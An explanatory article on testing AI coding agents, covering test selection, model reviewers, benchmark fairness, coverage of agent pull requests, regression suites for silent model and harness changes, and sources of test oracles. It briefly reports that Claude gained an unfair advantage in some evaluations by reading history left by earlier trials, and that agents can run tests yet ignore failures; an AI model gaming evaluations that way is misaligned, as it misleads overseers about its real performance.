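An agent in a large project may not know which tests to run. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) applies test selection to this problem. Its tool links a Python project's tests to its code using function calls, imports and naming conventions, such as `test_cart.py` for `cart.py`, and writes the links to a text file. The agent gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests in the file, run them and repair any failures.

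The main experiment used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that runs on a home computer. Alonso and colleagues compared the tool with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that told the agent to write tests first but did not name any existing tests to check:

| | Ordinary prompt | "Write tests first" | With the test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
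| Previously passing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

Two tasks account for nearly all of the fall from 562 broken tests to 155. In one task from the astronomy library astropy, the ordinary patch broke all 322 tests and the patch made with the map broke 12. In the other, the ordinary patch broke all 80 tests, and the agent with the map produced no patch. Without those two tasks, the rates are almost identical, at 1.8% and 1.7%. The number of patches that broke at least one test also hardly changed, from 26 of 86 to 25 of 74.

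The poor result for the "write tests first" prompt likewise depends on a few patches that broke everything, with four tasks accounting for 683 of its 799 broken tests. The map may help an agent avoid such failures, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. A quick run of almost any relevant test would also reveal them. A second experiment with 25 tasks and a different small model found no regressions with or without the map. Alonso and colleagues did not test any leading model, and their map is built by reading the code, so it misses what other static tools miss.

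### Asking another model to check the work

A team with few tests might ask a second model to review each change instead. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of finished implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong, without saying which was which. The models reviewed each implementation separately and could write and run their own tests. On average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

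Seven of the models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 92% of correct work and 77% of wrong work. By the Bayes' rule calculation used earlier for test suites, its approval multiplies the odds that a change is right by 1.2. If an agent is right 90% of the time, that raises the probability to about 91.5%, whereas a pass from a suite that catches 80% of faults raises it to 98%. The agent that wrote the wrong implementations in this experiment had missed their faults, so they were probably harder to spot than average, for tests as well as reviewers.

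### How many of the failures were unfair?

BOBA-Bench's tests have some of the same faults as those of other benchmarks. Cuadron and Gupta used GPT-5.6 to classify the causes of all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts. It flagged a third as possible benchmark problems, mostly because a hidden test seemed stricter than the instructions, or was broken or ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.1 then reran 1,733 doubtful cases. It confirmed a problem with the tests in 795, attributed 743 to the agent and left 195 undecided. By that count, problems with the benchmark caused about 17% to 21% of all failures, depending on whether the undecided cases are included.

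No person has checked these labels, and when two models labeled an earlier set of failures, they chose the same cause only 55% of the time. Few of the doubtful requests were impossible, since another model or attempt had passed 97% of them from a correct starting point. But an agent can pass an over-strict test by luck, so this doesn't show that the tests were fair.

The 51% completion rate is therefore probably too low, because one unfair test can spoil a chain of 20 requests. The comparisons between human and agent code, or between chains with and without a failure message, are more reliable because both sides faced the same tests. It is less clear how far the results apply to larger codebases. The median project had only 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain, and all the projects are in Python. In a larger codebase, an agent would have more existing behavior to break and would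 be less likely to read all the code first.

### Changed lines that no test runs

BOBA-Bench has tests for every request, but many real projects don't. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. They then ran the projects' full test suites on the merged pull requests they could build and measure, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python.

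Without the agents' own tests, the suites ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 65% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any of the changed lines, so the suite could pass whether or not those lines worked.

Low coverage is partly expected, since a regression suite can protect old behavior without running every new line. But older tests also missed many of the changed lines in bug fixes, which usually alter existing code. Among the fixes that came with new tests, the older tests ran 75% of the changed lines in Java and 36% in Python.

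The agents' tests filled only some of the gap in coverage. About half of the pull requests that changed code also changed tests. Among those the researchers could measure, the agents' tests raised average coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 36% of these Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones. Where it didn't rise, many of the Java changes already had full coverage, while the tests added in Python usually ran other code.

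Dipongkor and colleagues could not build every project. The Java projects they measured were smaller than average, so the Java figures in particular may not be typical. The Python projects were similar in size and popularity to the rest of the dataset.

Error handling had some of the worst coverage. The tests never ran 81% of the changed Python lines in code that catches errors, or 86% of those in Java, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. In the shop, this code handles timeouts from the payment company's server. An agent could break it while adding gift cards without failing any test. A coverage report for just the changed lines would show that no test had run them, and the owner could then ask for a test that uses a mock to simulate the timeout.

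## How can regression suites reveal silent changes in the model itself?

The agent can also change while the shop's code stays the same. An agent that handled refund requests well for months may start leaving out half of what the owner asked for. Other companies usually run the model and write the harness, and they can change either one without telling the shop. A regression evaluation, which reruns tasks the agent used to handle, can reveal the change before the agent has damaged much code.

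### What can change while the shop's code stays the same

At least five parts of a coding agent can change without any action by the shop:

- The model version. Companies often offer a model under a general name and decide which version answers. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, report that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023.
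- The default reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the harness sends to the model.
- Caching, which saves money by storing text that the model has already processed, and the related rules about how much of a long conversation the model receives again at each step.
- The rest of the harness, including its tools. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted ten releases a week for the coding agent Qwen Code and 18 for OpenCode. Most agents of this kind update themselves or press their users to update.

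Models have changed while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

Answers can also vary when nobody has changed anything. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that tiny rounding errors can make the same model answer differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. This happens even at settings that should remove all randomness. A different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed, so a useful test checks whether the answer is still acceptable.

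### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, asked for code only, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many people who suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated took this as proof.

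Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behavior but no loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do, while its behavior is what it does with a particular request. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Companies regularly adjust behavior afterwards with cheaper training called fine-tuning. By June, GPT-4 had started to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to format code. Those marks aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole reply, and the researchers had not checked whether the code inside was right.

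Chen and colleagues checked this in a revised version of the paper that October:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reply unedited | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, reply unedited | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

Formatting therefore explains the whole fall. GPT-4's code may have improved, although the rise from 26 to 35 of the 50 problems could be partly chance.

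A second dispute, about prime numbers, is harder to settle. In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether 500 numbers were prime, and all of them were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 mostly answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, regardless of whether the number was prime. But they had left out numbers with a factor below 30, which excluded roughly 95% of the composites in that range. When Chen and colleagues added 500 ordinary composites, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The June version had mostly stopped working through the problem step by step, even when asked to. In practice, users had lost a useful ability, whether or not more persistent instructions could have restored it.

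### Why a test of the whole pipeline catches a change of format

Suppose the shop's owner describes promotions in plain English, and a program asks GPT-4 to turn each description into a discount function. The program saves the reply as a Python file, which the checkout then runs. A test of the whole pipeline might look like this:

```
def test_promotion():
    reply = ask_model("Write a Python function discount(total) that "
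                      "takes 10% off totals of $100 or more. Code only.")
    save("promotion.py", reply)
    assert run("promotion.py", "discount(200)") == 180
```

With the March version, the file contains a working function and the test passes. With the June version, it contains the same function between two lines of formatting marks, so Python reports a syntax error and the test fails. An evaluation that removes the marks before grading would show GPT-4 improving from 52% to 70% while every new promotion in the shop failed. The evaluation would measure skill correctly, but the shop also depends on the format.

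The test alone doesn't show whether the model has lost a capability or changed its behavior, so the owner has to read the reply to find out. Here a line of code that strips the marks would fix the problem, whereas a lost capability might require another model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the distinction doesn't much help someone whose product has stopped working.

Very small changes in a model's output can break a program that depends on it. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% of the time in June, when it consistently capitalized the first letter. A program that searched for "[yes]" would have missed "[Yes]".

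Updates can also repair a pipeline. In another experiment, a program that answered questions using Wikipedia needed the model to write its commands in a fixed format. GPT-4's share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one case the March version found the right answer, but the program could not read it.

### Updates that help on average and still break something

An overall score can rise while individual answers get worse. Ma and colleagues studied this with five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released over 18 months. The models labeled online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts on two collections of comments. The researchers treated every pair of models as a possible update and compared them for each prompt and collection, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them.

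The effect often depended on the prompt. After one silent update to gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one collection fell by nearly 10 percentage points with the simplest prompt but rose by about 4 with a prompt that included examples. A team might therefore need to reconsider even a carefully chosen prompt after an update. Ma and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of prompts, as programmers do with code.

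In 88% of the cases where accuracy improved, at least one answer that had been right became wrong. A rule requiring every correct answer to stay correct would therefore have blocked most of the improvements. An overall average, however, can hide new failures concentrated in one group. In the GitHub dataset, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of all discussions but accounted for 90% of the new errors.

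As a compromise, Ma and colleagues propose sorting the cases into "slices" of similar ones and raising an alarm when the success rate in a slice falls by more than a set amount. For the shop, refunds, coupons and tax could each be a slice. Their slices relied on labels people had already added to the data, and *CASPER* (2026) builds on the idea with an automated method. The percentages don't predict how often an update will harm a coding agent today, because they come from old models and a task other than coding, and some of the pairs skip several versions.

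### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
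| clearing of old reasoning, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| system prompt that limited the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this trade acceptable, but users disagreed. The evaluations had detected the loss here, but Anthropic misjudged how much of a loss to accept. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default.

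The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company found the cause only after investigating for more than a week, partly because an unrelated experiment hid the bug in most of its staff's sessions.

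An ordinary integration test could have caught this bug if someone had thought to test a conversation that continues after a break. The test would set the clock forward by an hour, send several more messages, and check that the harness still sent the model all its reasoning since the break. A suite of short tasks that each start a new conversation would never reach the faulty code.

The third change added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final reply. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of testing. After the complaints, it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

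The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

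Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually. More of its staff will use the public build.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which other programs use to call the model directly. If the shop had tested the model through the API with its own small harness, every test could have passed while its daily work in Claude Code got worse. A regression evaluation therefore has to run the product the team uses, with the same settings.

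### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code with the same model

Users who notice a decline usually blame the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with a fixed model hosted on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

Later releases were not reliably better. The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, and some of the earliest releases had the best results. Companies charge for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and the number used per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

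The changes passed the project's more than 300 unit, integration and end-to-end tests, but none of those tests gave the agent a representative coding task or set a limit on tokens. Such tests can confirm that a search tool returns the right files without showing how many more searches the model will make after a change. For example, version 0.1.5 rewrote the agent's search tools and changed how the harness presents their results to the model. Token use rose by 52%, from about 217,000 to 330,000 per task, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%.

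The evidence about falls in quality is weaker than the evidence about cost. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in quality to the harness because the two runs of a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. But the runs disagreed the other 12.3% of the time, which implies a random error of about 2.5 percentage points in each release's score, so two identical releases could easily differ by 5 points. Among 35 identical releases, chance alone would put the best about 10 points above the worst. The actual gap was 16 points, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to tell which. The study also covers only one harness and one model.

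### Google's case for checking single actions

A lower benchmark score does not show what went wrong. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend adding behavioral evaluations, which each check one observable action. In their example, the test asks an agent about the weather in a Californian town and passes if the agent searches the web, however it words its reply. Other evaluations check that the agent asks a question when a request is unclear, or that it runs a validation tool after editing a build file.

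The shop could ask the agent for a small change to `discount` and check that it runs the test suite before reporting the work as finished. If this check used to pass and now fails, the owner knows which behavior has changed and can look for the cause in the instructions, the harness or the model. A benchmark score might fall by two points for the same reason without showing which behavior changed.

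Such checks can miss bad work, because an agent can run the tests and ignore the failures. They can also reject good work when an agent takes a valid route that nobody anticipated. Anthropic says agents often do this, so it advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls and prefers to grade the result. For complex tasks, Mullen and Gunderman largely agree, and suggest having a language model judge the outcome. They present behavioral evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and give no figures for how many regressions the method catches.

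They also advise against blocking a change because of one failed run, since the agent may have failed by chance. The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, sets out rules for this. Contributors run a new evaluation at least three times and label it "usually passes". They can promote it to "always passes" once nightly runs show it is stable. Reports give the pass rate for each model separately.

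### Building a suite for the shop's agent

The shop could start with 30 requests that the agent has handled before, including some that went wrong. For each one, the team saves the wording of the request, the code from just before the change, and the tests that a correct solution must pass. An ordinary regression suite keeps the tests fixed while the code changes. Here the request and the starting code stay fixed too, so a new failure must come from the agent, its surroundings or chance.

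Anthropic suggests looking for tasks in the bug tracker and customer support messages. It also recommends keeping a known solution for each task, which proves that the task is possible and that the tests accept a correct answer. Every trial should start from a clean copy, because in some of Anthropic's evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by earlier trials.

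The team should also pin whatever it can, including the dated model version, the harness and its own instructions, by keeping each at an exact version until someone decides to change it. It should set the reasoning effort explicitly, because a default can change, and turn off automatic updates. When a new version comes out, the team should run the suite on it first and adopt it only if it meets standards set in advance. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) calls this a compatibility gate. In exploratory tests on several model versions, Chishti found that tests aimed at particular risks could reveal regressions that overall scores missed.

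Pinning a model version has limits, because companies retire old versions and may change how they run a version without changing its name. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen suite whenever the model version or the prompts change. That works for changes the team knows about, but to catch silent ones, the team also has to run the suite on a schedule, perhaps once a week.

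The shop could run a cheaper check between full runs of the suite. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how an ordinary user can detect, from a model's answers alone, that a company has altered it. Such a check doesn't show whether the model is better or worse, but the shop could use it to decide when to run the full suite.

### How many trials are enough?

An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has only a 42% chance ($0.75^3$) of passing three trials in a row, so a test that required three successes would fail 58% of the time even if the agent hadn't changed. For such a task, the team has to compare success rates instead. Small failure rates also add up across a suite, as they do with flaky tests. If each of 30 tasks succeeds 98% of the time, there is only a 55% chance that all of them will succeed in a single run.

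Large falls on reliable tasks are fairly easy to detect. If a task that always passed now succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten trials is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The table gives the chance for other cases:

| New success rate | 1 trial | 3 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |
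| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

"Always passed" may really mean a success rate of 99%, however. With 30 such tasks and ten trials of each, the suite will probably show about three failures when nothing has changed. The team therefore needs a threshold for raising an alarm:

| Alarm if any task fails | False alarm in a run of the suite | Detects one task that has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
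| at least once in ten trials | 95% | 89% |
| at least twice | 12% | 62% |
| at least three times | 0.3% | 32% |

Running extra trials only on tasks that have failed works better than any of these. Suppose the team runs 20 more trials of every task that fails at least once, and raises an alarm if any task fails at least twice in its extra trials. The false alarm rate is then about 5%, and the chance of detecting the task whose pass rate fell is 83%. When nothing has changed, this adds about 60 trials on average to the original 300.

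*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends this idea by letting each test pass, fail or be inconclusive, with an inconclusive result calling for more trials. A statistical rule stops the trials once the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this rule cut the number of trials by 78%.

Small falls are much harder to detect. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent trials that each version needs is roughly:

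$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For a fall from 95% to 90%, the top of the fraction is about 1.08 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each version needs about 430 trials. If months of earlier runs have established the old rate precisely, the new version needs only about 185. If Anthropic's 3% drop was a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it this way would take about 2,900 trials per version.

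The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments cost roughly $0.45 to $1.10 per request. At that price, 860 trials for two versions would cost $400 to $950, and the 300-trial suite $135 to $330. The shop could afford the smaller suite every week or month, but probably not every night. Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 situations 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run.

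### Getting more from each trial

The figure of 430 assumes that the two versions' results are independent. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the team can compare them task by task. Kübler and colleagues do this with McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only the tasks on which the versions differ. If neither version is better, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either version.

For example, suppose the old version solves 190 of 200 tasks and the new one solves 182. Comparing the totals gives about a 6% chance that luck alone would produce a fall this large. Now suppose the new version fails nine tasks that the old one solved and solves one that the old one failed. If each of these ten differences were equally likely to favor either version, the chance of at least nine favoring the old one would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The evidence is stronger because this method ignores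 the hard tasks that both versions fail. With large benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops as small as 0.3%.

The choice of tasks also affects how easily a suite can detect a decline. *Agent Psychometrics* models success as depending on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Under this formula, if a change lowers the agent's ability by 0.5, its success rate falls from 98% to about 97% on tasks it solves reliably, and detecting this takes around 2,500 trials per version. On tasks it solved half the time, the rate falls to 38%, which takes only about 250 trials per version to detect. The reliable tasks are good for revealing a sudden break, such as a new output format, but a team that wants to notice a slight general decline should also keep some tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

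Trials also provide information besides success or failure. The rise in Qwen Code's token use was far easier to see than any change in the tasks solved, so the shop could record tokens and tool calls in every trial and set a limit for both. Bhardwaj's method of comparing records of agents' behavior, including their tool use, had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass rates alone never revealed. Some changes found this way may be harmless, so someone has to review them.

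### Moving tasks into the regression set

A team needs more than a short run of successes before it moves a task from a capability evaluation to the regression set. A task with an 80% success rate passes three times in a row about half the time. If the team moved it at that point, it would soon fail, and the failure would look like a regression even if the model had not changed.

After $n$ successes and no failures, the lowest plausible success rate at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$. That is 37% after three trials, 74% after ten, 86% after 20 and 95% after 60. The shop could promote a task after 20 successes and treat any failures in the next few weeks as a sign that the task was never fully reliable. Gemini CLI's use of nightly results serves the same purpose, and a team that already runs the task needs no extra runs to collect these trials.

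### Finding out which part changed

When the suite starts failing after an update to both the model and the harness, the team can test the old harness with the new model and the new harness with the old model. If only the runs with the new harness fail, the harness is probably responsible, and the team can go back to the old one. If neither update causes failures alone, the combination may be responsible. The same approach works for instructions, as when Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt one at a time. These tests require the old versions, which is another reason to pin them and to record the versions used in every run.

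Without such a comparison, people often guess wrong. After Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code regressions, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models "were not to blame", and he blamed the harness instead.

The shop's ordinary regression suite already runs on every change the agent makes, so the team can also watch for a change in the model by tracking how often the agent's first attempt fails. By the formula above, noticing a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 requests before the model changes and 200 after. A small shop might need months to make that many requests, and a run of unusually difficult ones would raise the failure rate just as a worse agent would. Rerunning the 30 frozen tasks would help distinguish the two.

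## Where can tests get the right answers from?

Every test of the shop's code needs a right answer to compare the code's output with. Anyone can work out that the answer for the receipt test is €180.00. A computer could generate a million more baskets overnight, with mixed tax rates, coupons and half-used gift cards, but somebody would still have to know what each customer should pay. Testers call this the oracle problem.

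Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Running it on 1900 takes no effort, but judging the result requires knowing that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Other programs have no such rule to look up. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes software that applies medical rules to data. Existing tools could generate random inputs that made the rules return different results, but it was unclear whether a given input ought to pass, fail, raise a warning or fall outside the rule.

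The easiest approach is to treat the program's current behavior as the right answer. Many regression tests do this, and so do tests that a model derives from the code. These tests catch later changes, but they miss any bug that was already there when the answer was recorded. Answers that don't depend on the current code come from four main sources.

### Expected values from a specification

The specification of the shop's discount is one sentence: 10% off any basket worth €100 or more. A person can turn it into a few tests without looking at the code:

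| Basket | Customer pays |
|---|---|
| €99.99 | €99.99 |
| €100.00 | €90.00 |
| €200.00 | €180.00 |

The middle row catches the old bug in which `>` stood where `>=` belonged.

This method fails where the specification is incomplete. Ten percent off €100.05 leaves €90.045, and the sentence doesn't specify whether the customer pays €90.04 or €90.05. It also doesn't specify whether a €95 basket with €6 delivery qualifies, so two careful programmers could write tests that contradict each other. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that it is unreasonable to assume a program has one true oracle, because engineers and users may disagree about the right result. For practical purposes, it lets the author of a change decide. If that author is an agent, it may settle the delivery question without the owner learning that the specification left it open.

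Most software probably has gaps like these. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) read the developers' own documentation for a selection of open-source programs and found it too vague to write tests from.

### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a shared collection of inputs and expected results for a published standard. Anyone who implements the standard can run it, and the people who wrote the suite have already settled many of the unclear cases. For example, the text `<p>One<p>Two` on a web page should produce two paragraphs, even though the first has no closing tag. The html5lib-tests suite contains 9,200 tests of how to read web pages. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that the developer Emil Stenström used coding agents to build JustHTML, a program that passes them all, and that he concluded a complete test suite lets an agent measure its own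 progress.

Such suites exist only where many people need software that does the same thing. The shop might find one for a file format it uses, but nobody has published one for its refund policy.

A suite is also only a sample of what users will do. According to Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project. (A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run.)

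### An older program, run side by side

Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's pricing code to make it faster. The old version can supply the answers:

```
for basket in last_months_baskets:
    assert new_total(basket) == old_total(basket)
```

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If a shop took 50,000 orders last month, it can use them as 50,000 tests without anyone working out the correct prices. Osmani recommends using randomly generated inputs or a sample of real traffic, and removing irrelevant differences, such as extra spaces, before comparing the outputs.

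The comparison treats the old program as correct, including its bugs. If the old code still has the `>` bug, it charges €100 for a €100 basket. A rewrite with the same bug passes, and a rewrite that follows the specification fails. Osmani therefore suggests keeping a list of approved changes, but somebody has to notice that the old result was wrong before they can add the correction.

The reference should also be independent. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed program first, a comparison among existing programs second, and agreement among several versions written by the same model last. They argue for this ranking conceptually and did not measure error rates, but it fits the earlier finding that models often make the same mistakes.

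An agent that reads the old and new code to look for differences can miss them. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study of one company's production code, tested this by removing one check from finished rewrites and asking agents to verify the work. When the code had only moved to new files, the agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. In a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74. A hidden test failed every time the check was missing. Running both versions could reveal many such omissions, however much the code had changed, if some input reached the missing check.

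### Properties that hold for every input

The last source needs neither an expected value nor an older program. In property-based testing, a programmer writes down something that should always be true, and a library generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. The best-known kind of property is the round trip, in which decoding an encoded value returns the original. For the shop, using the Python library Hypothesis, it might look like this:

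```
@given(integers(min_value=0, max_value=1_000_000))
def test_price_round_trip(cents):
    assert parse_price(format_price(cents)) == cents
```

Here `format_price(18005)` should return "€180.05", and `parse_price` should turn that text back into 18005. If an agent's code doesn't pad the cents with a zero, it returns "€180.5", which `parse_price` reads as 18050. About 9% of amounts fail this way, so the library finds a failing amount almost immediately. Testing only €25.99 and €9.50 by hand would miss the bug.

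Other properties relate the results of two runs. Testers may not know the right total for a complicated shopping basket, but the total should stay the same if the customer adds the items in a different order. They call this kind of property a metamorphic relation.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent look for properties in the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. In one bug, rounding errors sometimes made a function in NumPy, a numerical library, return negative random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values. In another, a function that should have split a dictionary into pieces that fit back together returned the first piece repeatedly. Maintainers accepted fixes for both.

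Two of the researchers examined 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs. The wrong reports often came from properties that sounded reasonable but the developers had never intended. For example, the agent expected a function that calculates Easter to return a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that the non-Sunday dates were deliberate and came from differences between calendars. Before they discussed their scores, the two reviewers agreed only modestly more often than chance, so even people found it hard to tell a bug from a design decision.

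For example, the shop owner's discount rule breaks the seemingly safe property that a bigger basket never costs less. A €99 basket costs €99, but a €100 basket costs €90. Only the owner can say whether that is a mistake.

Round trips have a different weakness, which is that they can miss a mistake made in both directions. If both price functions treat the stored number as whole euros instead of cents, 18000 becomes "€18000.00" and then 18000 again. The test passes on every input while customers see prices a hundred times too high. Monperrus reports a case in which an agent's tools translated a multiplication wrongly and so calculated the wrong positions in lists of data. The test program passed because it wrote and read its lists at the same wrong positions. The fault appeared only when a program had to read a list that Linux had written.

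Even thousands of inputs can miss a rare case. The `>` bug violates the property that every basket of €100 or more gets a discount, but only at exactly €100. If the library picked evenly from a million possible amounts, 10,000 tries would have about a 1% chance of finding the bug. A formal proof would cover every amount, but the table of three expected values is enough here.

### Anthropic's C compiler

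Tests with good answers from an outside source can let agents build much larger systems than a shop. In an experiment published in February 2026, Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. They worked in parallel for two weeks, and their nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database SQLite. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" for the open-source compiler GCC.

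Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Running every test took too long, so the harness had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so the agent could recognize a regression, but it differed between agents so that together they covered every test.

Carlini reports that near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones or made fixes. Carlini then built a continuous integration pipeline and enforced it more strictly, so that new changes could not break working code. Continuous integration can't supply a correct change when it rejects a bad one. Carlini also tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed.

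Linux posed a different problem. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures that agents can share out, but compiling Linux is one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a form of differential testing that used GCC as the reference:

1. Compile a random selection of most of the Linux files with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
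2. Run the result. If it works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If it fails, recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, to narrow down the fault.

Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for those combinations.

The compiler has weaknesses that don't show up in a 99% pass rate. Even with all optimizations on, it produces slower code than GCC with all optimizations off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini warns that with autonomous agents it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

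### Several kinds of answer at once

TinyMonOS, which Monperrus describes, is a small operating system with its own compiler and other build tools. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all of it. Of the 113 defects recorded in the system, 45 produced no error message. In one, the compiler misread a symbol in the source code, so every "b" typed acted as a backspace. A check that only looked for crashes would have missed this, but a test that typed "build" and compared the screen with the expected text failed because the screen showed "uild".

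The agent used existing tools as references while they were available. It rewrote the operating system to suit its own compiler but kept compiling it with GCC, so the new compiler could not have caused any test failures at that stage. Once the old tools were gone, it tested a property instead. It had its compiler compile the compiler's own source code, had the resulting compiler compile the same source code again, and checked that the two outputs were identical byte for byte.

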